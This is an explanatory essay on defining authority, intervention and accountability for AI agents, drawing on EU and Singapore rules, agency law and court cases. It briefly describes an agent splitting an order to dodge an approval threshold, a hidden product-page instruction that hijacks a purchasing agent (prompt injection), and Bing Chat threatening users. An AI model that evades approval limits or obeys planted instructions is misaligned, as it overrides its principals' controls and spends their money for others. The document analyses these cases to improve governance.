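# Authority, intervention and accountability: defining the terms used to govern autonomous AI systems

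## The three words and the systems they are applied to

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions, such as payments or file changes, through software tools. Companies use agents to write code, serve customers, sort IT requests and buy things. Legislators, standards bodies and companies have begun to write rules for these systems, and the rules rely on three words: authority, intervention and accountability. An agent should act within its authority, people should be able to intervene when it goes wrong, and someone should be accountable for the result. Few people would object, partly because the words are so loose that a lawyer, a security engineer and a manager can all agree to the same sentence but understand it differently.

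### What makes a system an agent

EU law does not define "AI agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a guidance page on the EU's main AI law, says that people use the term colloquially for different kinds of artefact. It records broad agreement only that an agent takes in input from its environment and acts on that input in ways that may affect the environment, which is also true of a thermostat. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, also starts from the lack of consensus, but it lists features that a thermostat lacks: some independent planning and decision-making, over multiple steps, towards a goal a user has set.

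*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a technical paper on controls for agents, defines an agent more precisely, as a system in which a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) decides while the system is running which actions to take, in what order, and how many. The model only produces text. Software around it treats some of that text as a request to use a tool, such as a database query or a payment service, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. The paper calls the resulting sequence an execution path, and its main point is that nobody can judge a step without knowing the steps before it. For example, an email to a supplier may be harmless on its own, but it could leak salary data if the agent opened the payroll file in the previous step.

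Conventional automation follows steps written in advance. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (2025) describes a workflow as a system for doing tasks in a particular order, which an engineer can draw as a graph with a node for each decision point and arrows for the sequence. Even if a language model does one of the tasks, such as reading invoices, the system still follows the predefined process. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in smaller companies, similarly distinguishes agents from robotic process automation, which is software that repeats predefined steps through fairly stable interfaces. It also doesn't count chatbots that only answer questions as agents.

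A conventional program for restocking a warehouse might order 50 more filters from a named supplier whenever fewer than 20 remain. Anyone who reads the code knows what it can order, so approving the rule means approving the orders. An agent instructed to keep the warehouse stocked may look up stock levels, read a sales forecast, compare suppliers and pick a part, and no line of code contains the order it eventually places. Whoever approved the agent approved a goal and a set of tools, but it is much less clear what else that approval covered.

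Most company deployments, according to IMDA, mix fixed rules with some autonomy. IMDA also distinguishes between the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow and the degree to which it decides for itself how to proceed, although "autonomous" is often used for both. A coding agent might be free to search any file to diagnose a fault but unable to change any of them. The degree of autonomy can also vary between tasks for the same agent. Dayos, a business software company in IMDA's case studies, lets its IT agent close password resets and other easily reversed requests without an engineer. These make up about 60 per cent of tickets. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent is not allowed to handle production deployments or security changes at all.

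### The people and companies around it

The AI Act sorts companies by role. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The everyday word for roughly the same party is "developer". A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use.

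The person who types prompts into an AI system is not necessarily its deployer. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, interprets "under its authority" as requiring some control over the system. On that reading, a bank that runs a customer-service chatbot is probably a deployer because it controls how the chatbot responds, whereas a customer who asks the chatbot questions is not. Recital 13, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, acknowledges that the use of a system may affect people other than the deployer. These can include people who never use the system, such as a job applicant whom an AI recruitment agent ranks last.

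Supply chains are often longer than this. IMDA's map places companies that train models, run platforms, build applications and supply tools upstream of the deployer, and one company may fill several of these roles. "User" has the least settled meaning of the labels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so a chatbot that consults a specialised medical agent is a user. In AP2 (the Agent Payments Protocol), an open technical specification for purchases by agents, the user is always the human individual who delegates the task. The legal term "principal" avoids this confusion because it means the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The medical agent's principal is still a person or an organisation, even if its user is a chatbot.

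### Authority, intervention and accountability in current documents

Within the AI Act alone, "authority" has at least four meanings. A market surveillance authority is a public body. A deployer's authority over a system means control, on CDBF's reading. Article 3 also refers to bodies that exercise "public authority", which is a legal power over other people. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", which seems to mean the authority that comes with a job, such as a shift supervisor's permission to halt a line that a trainee may not. None of the 68 definitions in Article 3 as originally enacted is for authority on its own, intervention or accountability.

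Security engineers usually use "authority" to mean something a computer can check. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ask how an agent can "prove its authority to perform a specific action". Most of the technologies they consider are ways to issue, carry and check digital credentials. AP2's designers similarly use signed digital mandates to verify that a user gave an agent "specific authority for a particular purchase". A buyer who is present signs the exact cart and price, while one who will be absent signs an Intent Mandate, which may state product categories or particular items, acceptable payment methods and an expiry time. The designers also call the user "the ultimate authority", so the specification uses the word for both a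 credential and a person.

IMDA's framework uses "authority" in two senses that can conflict. In one place, it means the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow. In another, the list of risks includes actions outside an agent's "permitted scope or authority", such as proceeding without the human approval that company policy requires. If the agent's permissions let it skip the approval, it has stayed within its authority in the first sense but exceeded it in the second.

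"Intervention" has at least as wide a range of meanings, since it can refer to acts by different parties at different times. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer with reason to think that a high-risk system may present a risk must "suspend the use of that system", and Article 14, on human oversight, provides for a stop button. (The European Commission gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the dates from which the high-risk requirements will apply.) In IMDA's framework, a person can intervene "by taking over the agent's work or pausing the agent". The word also covers the approval that an engineer at the Chinese technology company Tencent gives before a coding agent runs a command, and rate limits that cut off excessive tool use with no person involved.

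Changing the agent itself can also count as intervention. Cyber Sierra, another company among IMDA's cases, found that its agent for filling in security questionnaires was drawing on expired documents. Its engineers reorganised the documents "rather than intervening on the agent". In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) have people approve, override and correct an agent's actions, and want the corrections to improve the system over time. That comes close to counting retraining as intervention. The difference matters because a stop button ends one run, while retraining may change every later run but does nothing about an order already sent.

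The documents use "accountability" for things ranging from paperwork to money. *Article 17* of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have an "accountability framework", which is in effect a written list of which managers and staff are responsible for what. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on agent identity, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo tie accountability to verifying the identity and permissions of whoever attempts a transaction. They warn that employees who lend their passwords to agents create "accountability gaps". The records will carry the employee's name whether the employee or the agent acted. For Cheng and colleagues, accountability requires that an agent's decisions "remain attributable and explainable", which they achieve through a journal of inputs, reasoning, policy conditions and actions.

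In AP2, by contrast, accountability concerns who bears the loss if an agent makes a fraudulent or mistaken purchase: the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or the payment network. The signed mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the protocol leaves it to payment networks to establish the principles of liability. Such a dispute may end in a lawsuit, which is very different from a log. For Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, accountability involves explaining one's conduct to a forum that can pass judgement, and a complete log falls far short of that if no one ever asks about it.

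This looseness does less harm among human employees. A buyer in a purchasing department usually has the login, the job and the legal power to commit the firm, so colleagues rarely need to ask which of the three they mean by "authority", but an agent may have only the login. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026), which compares seven countries and the EU, observes that existing policy instruments often do not directly address the questions of authority, monitoring and intervention that agents raise. There is interest, at least on the technical side, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses to NIST's draft.

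### An order at 02:14

Suppose a firm runs a purchasing agent with a spending limit of 10,000 euros a month and an instruction to keep the warehouse stocked. At 02:14 one night, it orders 8,000 euros' worth of an obsolete part. The firm can cancel the order until 02:24. The duty manager receives an alert at 02:15 but doesn't read it until 02:31.

IMDA illustrates how one mistake can grow into a larger one with an agent that invents an inventory figure and then orders far too much or far too little stock. The purchasing case is useful because its facts are few and undisputed, yet people can still disagree about how to describe what happened.

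It is unclear whether the agent had authority to place the order. The sum was below the limit, the agent evidently had the technical means to buy, and nobody had told it to avoid obsolete parts. But the firm set the limit so that the agent could keep the warehouse stocked, and a part that nobody needs does not obviously help with that. An Intent Mandate of the kind AP2 provides for might have named permitted products. This firm stated an amount and a purpose, so someone has to decide how far the purpose restricts purchases within that amount.

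The order could still be cancelled for nine minutes after the alert, but the responsible manager did not read the message in time. One could say that the manager had the power to intervene and failed to use it, or that having to read a message within nine minutes in the middle of the night hardly counts as having that power. The firm could also rewrite the agent's instructions the next morning, if that counts as an intervention, but the parts would still be on their way.

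It is unclear who must answer for the 8,000 euros. The firm put the agent to work, someone in the firm chose the limit and wrote the instruction, someone built the agent, and the duty manager was on call. Each of them can say that another is responsible. It is also unclear to whom they would answer, since the firm's directors, the supplier waiting for its money and a court would each ask for a different kind of explanation. The agent's logs may record every step without settling either question.

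## What a definition must settle before a system can be built to it

An engineer who builds the cancel function for the purchasing agent needs to know what "intervene" means. More careful drafting by the lawyers may not settle this, because it removes only some of the reasons people read the same word differently. In *Seeing sense*, Durant finds polysemy, vagueness and contestability even in the core vocabulary of law.

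Polysemy is a form of ambiguity in which one word has several meanings. IMDA's "authority" is ambiguous in this way because it covers both what an agent's permissions allow and what company policy allows. The drafter can easily fix this by picking one meaning or using two words.

A word with only one meaning can still be vague if that meaning has no exact boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* illustrates this with bald tyres. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber can't make it bald, but anyone who repeats that step often enough must conclude that no tyre ever goes bald. Someone has to set a limit, such as a minimum tread depth, or appoint a person to decide the doubtful cases, because choosing between meanings would not settle them.

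The philosopher W. B. Gallie described a third problem in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He thought that people could defend rival uses of some words with respectable arguments, although no argument would ever settle the dispute. He imagines a game like skittles, with no points or referees, in which "the champions" are whoever plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and each team's supporters insist that theirs are the champions, knowing that the others disagree. They disagree because the word praises an achievement with several parts, which people rank differently. Gallie thought that "art" and "democracy" worked the same way.

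He also considered the objection that the teams may be playing different games under one name. He answered that they are competing for the same title if they all model their play on a common exemplar, such as an admired earlier team, and differ over which of its qualities matter most.

Gallie's answer gives a rough test for a disputed word in AI rules, which is whether the people disputing it share an exemplar. A security engineer who calls a valid credential "authority" and a lawyer who uses the word for the right to commit a firm don't share one, and would probably stop arguing if they had a separate word for each meaning. "Accountability" looks more like a contested concept. Two people might both admire the way a minister answers to parliament, but one values the public explanation and the other values the resignation. Drafting can't settle that disagreement, so someone with the standing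 to choose has to say which value comes first, and should expect the other side to keep objecting.

### Words borrowed from psychology

Ambiguity does the most harm when nobody notices it. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* that ambiguity has gone unnoticed in much of the vocabulary that companies and legislators apply to agents, including "learning", "memory", "values", "compliance" and "trust". Psychologists and management scholars developed these terms for people, who have bodies and life histories, and readers carry their expectations about people over to agents.

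Trust is probably the best example Lasser-Chere and colleagues give. If a junior buyer handles small orders well for a year, a manager may raise the buyer's spending limit. The manager assumes that the year's conduct reveals something about the buyer's character, and that character carries over to unfamiliar situations. A good year from an agent shows that its outputs were reliable under that year's conditions. Lasser-Chere and colleagues accept that engineers have always judged software by its past performance, but they object to treating that record as evidence of character. They would authorise an agent only for conditions in which it has already performed well.

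The paper traces the problem to six assumptions, including that an agent has a continuous self and that its behaviour reveals inner states as a person's would. According to the paper, these lead to misplaced trust, overly broad authorisation, responsibility that shifts from people to the agent, and reliance on the agent's own account of what it did. It proposes a six-question audit of policies and contracts, with replacements for suspect words, such as "retrieved context" for "memory" and "output selection" for "decision".

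Some of their readings are strained. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for human overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of a high-risk system. They think this models oversight as a relationship between two minds, but drivers can understand the capacities and limitations of their brakes. Their complaint about Article 15, which requires systems to "perform consistently", is more useful. A company might meet that requirement by showing stable behaviour in familiar conditions, even if it had no way to detect that conditions had changed or to restore an earlier version.

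The paper's evidence is thin, as its authors mostly admit. Its argument is conceptual, and its main demonstration is its reading of the EU AI Act. The only incident it describes in any detail, as a motivating illustration, is that of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which professed love to a journalist and threatened users in February 2023. Microsoft wrote that long conversations could make the model "confused", and it limited their length. The paper suggests that the word steered the company towards managing the model as if it were a confused person, but it concedes that an engineer who didn't think of the model that way might have set the same limit, and that different words might have changed nothing. Two of the three authors also work at Redpanda, a software company, and recommend an enforcement architecture that they developed there.

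The paper supports a rule that definitions should name an operation someone can check, though I don't think its evidence requires anyone to ban the word "decision". For example, someone can test "the payment service rejects any order above the limit" in an afternoon, whereas "the agent respects its spending limit" invites a judgement about the agent's temperament.

### What a definition is for

Even a clear definition may suit one purpose and fail at another. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI alone, such as "artificial general intelligence" and "transformative AI". It identifies three purposes for defining such terms (building the technology, studying its effects on society, and regulating it) and doesn't try to find the correct definition. A researcher may want to mark out a long-range technical goal,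 while a regulator needs to know which companies have to comply.

AI researchers and policymakers seem to prefer different definitions of AI. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) surveyed two samples of AI researchers, of 98 and 86 people, and compared their answers with published policy documents. The researchers favoured definitions based on technical function, while the policy documents tended to compare machines with human thinking and behaviour. Definitions based on human likeness fit hypothetical future systems better than they fit many systems already in use. The paper also cites earlier work in which city employees did not count automated licence plate readers as AI, so a law on "AI" might not have been applied to those devices.

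A definition can also cause problems when a regulator borrows it from a body with a different purpose. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents, and found that most regulatory definitions derive from those of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. A 2024 OECD memorandum describes an "AI model" in five partly conflicting ways and expressly leaves liability aside. These conflicts are tolerable there because the memorandum is not binding. But the EU AI Act draws on the same family of definitions and gives model providers and system providers different duties, so a company may need to know exactly where the model ends.

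Sun and colleagues respond with two definitions of each term, a conceptual one that explains what the thing is and an operational one that lets people sort actual cases. In their operational version, a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, while a system adds an interface and the configuration that connects everything. When they sort the parts of a chatbot, the trained weights belong to the model, but the standing instructions that a company stores for it do not. So if the firm rewrites its purchasing agent's instructions, it changes the system but not the model.

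The Institute for Law & AI reports six criteria for comparing definitions, taken from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett. A legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. The institute adds that a developer should be able to tell in advance whether a definition will cover a given model, and warns that the criteria can conflict, most obviously precision and flexibility. Sun and colleagues also ask that a non-specialist be able to decide a case from the text alone, using features that someone can observe or document. They want the text to include examples and explicit exclusions for marginal cases.

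### A checklist, and one sentence that fails it

Those criteria mainly help to decide which systems a law covers. "Intervene" is harder to define than "AI system" because it describes something one party does to another, so a definition has to specify the parties and the action. It also has to specify a time, because the firm could cancel the 02:14 order at 02:20 but not at 02:30. Words like "can" and "able" may describe either a fact or a right, and the definition has to make clear which is meant. To deal with vagueness, it needs a test that two assessors would apply in the same way and a decision about borderline cases.

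Many AI policies contain some version of the sentence "a human must be able to intervene". It leaves nearly everything on this list undecided.

| A buildable definition must | What the sentence leaves undecided |
|---|---|
| Name the parties and the action | Which human? Must the developer or the deployer make intervention possible? Does intervening mean cancelling an order, stopping the agent or changing its instructions? |
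| Fix the time of the test | Must the ability exist on the day the firm launches the agent, at the moment of each order, or for as long as the supplier accepts cancellations? |
| Say whether it describes a fact or a right | Does "able" mean that the cancel button works, or that the firm allows the duty manager to press it? |
| Give a test that two assessors would apply alike | Is it enough to press the button in the office, or must an assessor send an alert at night and time the response? |
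| Decide borderline cases | Was a manager who slept through the alert able to intervene? Does a spending limit that someone set last month count as human intervention? |

Two competent assessors could therefore apply the sentence to the night of the obsolete part and disagree about whether the firm had complied.

The firm could instead write: "While the supplier still accepts cancellations, the manager on duty has permission to cancel any order the purchasing agent places, and does so within five minutes of an alert in at least nine of ten unannounced night-time drills." It could add that sleeping through an alert counts as a failure and that an automatic limit doesn't count as intervention. The numbers are arbitrary, but two assessors who ran the same drills would be measuring the same thing.

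A definition can pass the checklist and still be a bad one. The manager could pass every drill by cancelling whatever the alert mentions without looking at it. If the firm wanted human judgement, its definition is clear but doesn't require any. The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for a similar problem in legislation, where lawmakers choose a term to stand in for their goal but the term fails to match it.

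### The case for leaving terms open

The Institute's examples of misspecification are also good arguments against sharp definitions. The Outer Space Treaty of the late 1960s was meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and it banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space on a path that didn't strictly count as an orbit. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a high-performance computer by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to update the figure six times within a decade as ordinary computers got faster.

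People who want to evade a sharp line can see how far they can go. An agent may evade it even without bad intent. If a firm requires approval for orders above 5,000 euros, an agent trying to restock quickly might split an 8,000-euro order into two orders of 4,000.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought some openness was unavoidable. His example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly excludes cars but leaves doubt about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argues that laws must refer mainly to general classes of people, acts and things, and depend on people to recognise the instances. He called the resulting uncertainty at the edges "open texture". Bix writes in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (1991) that Hart considered it an advantage, because it allows sensible interpretation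 in situations the rule-makers did not foresee.

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart, doubted that a rule's words alone could settle even the clear cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asks whether a ban on vehicles in a park would apply to a working military truck that local patriots want to mount there as a memorial. The truck is undoubtedly a vehicle, but the rule was hardly meant for it. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, takes Fuller's point to be that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself.

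Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it down an English road behind his tractor, although the law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not regard a chicken coop as a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed, partly because the law aimed to protect road surfaces and iron wheels could damage them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that everyone involved knew what "vehicle" meant, but they disagreed about what Parliament had done by using the word in that law.

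Lawyers often describe the drafter's choice as one between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on careless driving is a standard. No legislature could list every careless thing a driver might do, so the standard leaves drivers, and later judges, to work out what care requires. A requirement for "effective" intervention has the same advantage. It would cover a company that installs a stop button nobody can reach, even if no drafter foresaw this. It also avoids fixing a technical definition in statute while the technology is still changing.

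This argument is strong, and I think it is mostly right for statutes, but it depends on courts. A statute can leave a standard open because someone will eventually decide how it applies in each dispute. In Burr's case, the judges heard the arguments after he had towed the coop, they had time to consider the law's purpose, and the appeal court could correct the magistrates.

### Software has to answer now

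The purchasing agent's permission check must allow or refuse each order. If the firm's policy permits "reasonable purchases" without defining "reasonable", the code must still treat each order as one or the other. Even if the check does nothing, the order either goes through or doesn't. A programmer therefore ends up defining the term, perhaps without realising there was anything to decide, and no one debates whether an order is reasonable before the supplier receives it.

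The software could refer doubtful orders to a person, which is often sensible and leaves room for judgment in the cases that need it. Someone still has to specify when the software should refer an order and what it should do by default if nobody replies. At night, the software may handle more orders by default than the person decides.

A language model can apply a standard, which weakens both the old contrast between judges and computers and the case for giving software sharp rules. A model that checks whether each purchase makes sense for the warehouse might have caught the obsolete part, which the spending limit did not. But a model may give different answers about the same order on different runs, its answers set no precedent, and nobody can appeal them unless the firm has assigned someone to hear appeals. The firm can at least measure the inconsistency by running the same hundred orders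 through the check twice and comparing the results with those of two human assessors.

Leaving a term open therefore fails when an action takes effect before anyone entitled to interpret the rule has reviewed it, especially if nobody can undo the action. Legislators can avoid this without putting every detail in the statute. Sun and colleagues recommend a layered approach, in which the statute sets the outer boundary and regulators put the details in secondary documents that are easier to revise. "Intervene" could stay broad in the law as long as someone writes down a narrower meaning before engineers start building the system, and people outside the project can challenge that meaning. For the purchasing agent, that might mean holding every doubtful order until the morning, even though a shelf will sometimes be empty as a result.

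## Authority as a right to act, distinct from capability and permission

"Authority" has at least four established senses, and the purchasing agent may have it in some but not in others. An engineer, a lawyer and a warehouse manager could therefore disagree about whether the agent had authority to place the 02:14 order, and all be right. The engineer sees in the log that the payment service accepted the agent's credentials. The lawyer thinks the firm owes the supplier 8,000 euros. The manager says that nobody allowed the agent to buy useless parts.

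### Legal power

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld described the most basic sense of authority in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). He thought lawyers used "right" for several different things, including privileges and powers. Someone with a privilege to do something wrongs nobody by doing it, while someone with a power can change a person's legal position. If a seller offers a van for 5,000 euros, the buyer has a power, because accepting the offer obliges the buyer to pay and the seller to hand over the van.

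People can have a power that they have no right to use. Suppose an owner leaves a watch for repair at a shop that also sells watches, and the shop sells it to a customer who suspects nothing. Under US sales law, the customer usually gets the owner's title to the watch, even though the shop had no right to sell it and may have to compensate the owner.

Hohfeld analysed the appointment of an agent in the same way, as a grant of powers to change the principal's legal position. He also called the word "authority" "very ambiguous and slippery", because lawyers used it both for what the principal had said and done and for the powers that resulted. If authority means a power, the only question about the 02:14 order is whether it created a debt, and the firm's wishes matter only if they affect the answer.

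### Actual, apparent and ratified authority

Agency law, the law on acting for others, determines when such powers arise. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, distinguishes three routes. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wants it to act as it does. It has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that it may act for the principal, and that belief comes from the principal's own conduct. In ratification, the principal accepts an unauthorised act afterwards, which gives it the same effect as an authorised one.

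A firm that dismisses its buyer on Monday but doesn't tell its suppliers may still have to pay for what the buyer orders on Tuesday. The buyer no longer has actual authority, but a supplier who has dealt with the buyer for years has good reason to think that authority continues.

The rules fit software awkwardly. A purchasing agent may have no beliefs to assess, and the Restatement's commentary says that a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense, only an instrument of the people who use it. Courts can still ask similar questions about the firm and the supplier. A human buyer who knew the part was obsolete could hardly have thought the firm wanted it, so actual authority looks doubtful. The supplier saw an ordinary order from a customer's account and probably had no reason to question it. If the firm learns what happened and then resells the parts for its own benefit, it has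 probably ratified the purchase.

Trades made by software can bind the parties even when the price is absurd. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that a cryptocurrency exchange had no right to reverse trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software.

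Of these, actual authority is the closest to what rules on AI agents usually need: a right to act for someone, within limits, granted by a party entitled to grant it. Apparent authority is a power without that right. It protects the supplier, and it would be odd for a firm to cite it as proof that its agent behaved properly.

### Authorisation in a computer

Computer security separates authentication, which establishes whose account is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that account may make it. Butler Lampson's *Protection* (1971) describes a standard model of authorisation, a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other resource, and a list of permitted operations in each cell. In this sense, the purchasing agent was authorised if the relevant cell contained "place order".

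The access that someone has configured a computer to allow an agent is better called permission than authority. An administrator may fill in the wrong cell in an access table by accident, and the computer will enforce the mistake as reliably as a correct entry. Permission is also different from capability, which is what the agent is technically able to do.

### Legitimate authority

Political philosophers use "authority" for a right to direct other people, who then have a duty to obey. A robber can make people hand over their money but has no such right. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people do better at following the reasons that already apply to them by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. For example, a patient has good reason not to take medicines that are dangerous together, and will probably do better at avoiding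 them by following a pharmacist's instructions than by studying chemistry. Raz thought such an instruction should replace the patient's own weighing of the considerations it covers, rather than be added as one more consideration.

Thomas Christiano gives a rival account in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). Citizens disagree about justice, and each tends to favour arrangements that suit people like themselves. He argues that a democratic assembly has authority because it gives everyone an equal say despite this disagreement. Someone who ignores its decisions treats their own judgement as superior to everyone else's, even if they are right.

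Raz's and Christiano's accounts could give different answers about whether software can have authority. Raz wrote about people and institutions, but a navigation program that reliably finds the quickest route might pass something like his test for authority over a driver in a hurry. For Christiano, finding good routes could not give the program a right to direct a city's traffic, although an elected council might decide to use it. The two theories become relevant when an agent starts telling people what to do, as an AI shop manager might, but not when it handles a supplier's invoice.

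### Where capability, permission and authority come apart

The purchasing firm could face any of the following cases. In each, the agent's authority depends on whether someone entitled to give it the right to act has done so.

| Case | Capability | Permission | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders filters that the warehouse needs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It orders 8,000 euros' worth of an obsolete part | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
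| A director approves a 12,000-euro pump, but the payment service still enforces the old limit | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent knows how to change a supplier's bank details, but the system blocks it and nobody has asked for the change | Yes | No | No |
| The firm approves a new supplier and opens an account, but the supplier takes orders only by telephone | No | Yes | Yes |

Stricter access controls would help with the obsolete part, but they would also block more purchases that the firm has approved, such as a pump that a warehouse needs tonight.

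*Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, by Bucci and Lu, draws the same distinction between what a system can do and what it has a right to do. It is an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body that develops specifications for digital identity. Bucci and Lu observe that people know being able to do something does not give them the right to do it, whereas software systems need explicit controls. Without these, the systems act "to the limits of what they can do" and the distinction disappears in practice. Bucci and Lu also warn that a credential may record a class of permitted actions but leave out the purpose, as the purchasing agent's spending limit does.

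### The confused deputy

A program can also use a legitimate permission for someone who has no right to the result. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the company had given it permission to write to files in the compiler's directory, where the billing records were also kept.

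One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Every check worked as designed. Hardy argued that the compiler acted for both the company and the customer and had no way to keep their authority apart. When it asked to open a file, it could not indicate whose authority it was using. A rule in the compiler against writing to the billing file would have protected that file, but every other sensitive file, and every new way of naming one, would have needed another rule.

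His remedy was to have the customer supply a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The customer could not have supplied a token for the billing file, so the compiler would have had nothing to misuse. Security engineers call such a token a "capability", though the word usually means what a system is technically able to do.

The purchasing agent can be tricked in the same way. Suppose a supplier hides a line of text on a product page telling purchasing software to order 50 units. If the agent treats the line as an instruction, it spends the firm's money as the supplier wishes, using valid credentials and perhaps staying below the limit. Hardy's tokens would help if the firm issued one for a particular product, but much less if it issued one for any purchase up to 10,000 euros, because the agent would still have to work out whose instructions it was following.

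### Whether advice exercises authority

Bucci and Lu claim more broadly that no automated system generates its own authority, because it can only exercise what a principal has granted. This is true of actual authority. Apparent authority can arise without a grant, although it still depends on something the principal did. Raz's test doesn't require a grant either, so the claim is much less secure if "authority" includes the right to direct people.

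They also claim that software exercises authority only when it commits resources or changes something in its environment, so a system that only gives advice exercises none. A program that recommends an order, for example, would exercise authority only if it also sent the order. They recognise that software can shape the outcome by filtering and ranking options, but they still treat the line between advising and acting as central to deciding who should govern a system and how.

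A German credit score is a difficult case for this distinction. SCHUFA, a credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA for details of her data. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it worked, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also said that lenders made the actual decisions. A court in Wiesbaden referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice.

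Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, and refusing someone credit clearly had a significant enough effect. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the open question was whether a score counted as a decision.

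In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges held that a credit-scoring agency itself makes an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on its score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", a phrase that Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* treats as crucial. The judges were also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank made a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank how the score worked, and the bank generally wouldn't know. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that the scoring agency must therefore comply with Article 22, as must the lender. The judges sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring anyway.

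The ruling doesn't refute Bucci and Lu's claim in Hohfeld's terms, because SCHUFA's score neither created nor cancelled a loan, and the bank kept the power to refuse. But the ruling undermines how they use the claim. A firm can't assume that its software avoids the rules for decision-makers because a person formally makes the choice.

Article 22 protects individuals, so it does not cover an order for warehouse filters. A recruitment agent that ranks job applicants comes much closer to being covered, especially if managers never interview anyone below tenth place. Calling its output a recommendation would do little to settle whether the article applies, because the court's test is how heavily people rely on the output. Agreement alone can be misleading evidence of reliance, since managers may agree with good advice after checking it. Whether they really check it is a separate question about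 human oversight.

### A customer's permission and a website's refusal

Authority has to come from someone entitled to grant it, and Amazon and the AI company Perplexity disagree about who that is. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store. The assistant didn't send the identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

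Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's store. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and it treated Amazon's refusal as decisive.

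The appeal judges lifted the ban on 4 August without deciding whose decision prevails. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) depends on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the help of the assistant, which is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because Perplexity had probably not entered Amazon's computers, the judges did not need to decide whether it was authorised to.

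The judges in the Amazon case were also reluctant to read a criminal statute broadly, because ordinary customers might then face charges for helping Perplexity gain access. The same court had earlier, however, held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had consented. The judges in the Amazon case pointed out that the earlier decision had simply assumed access.

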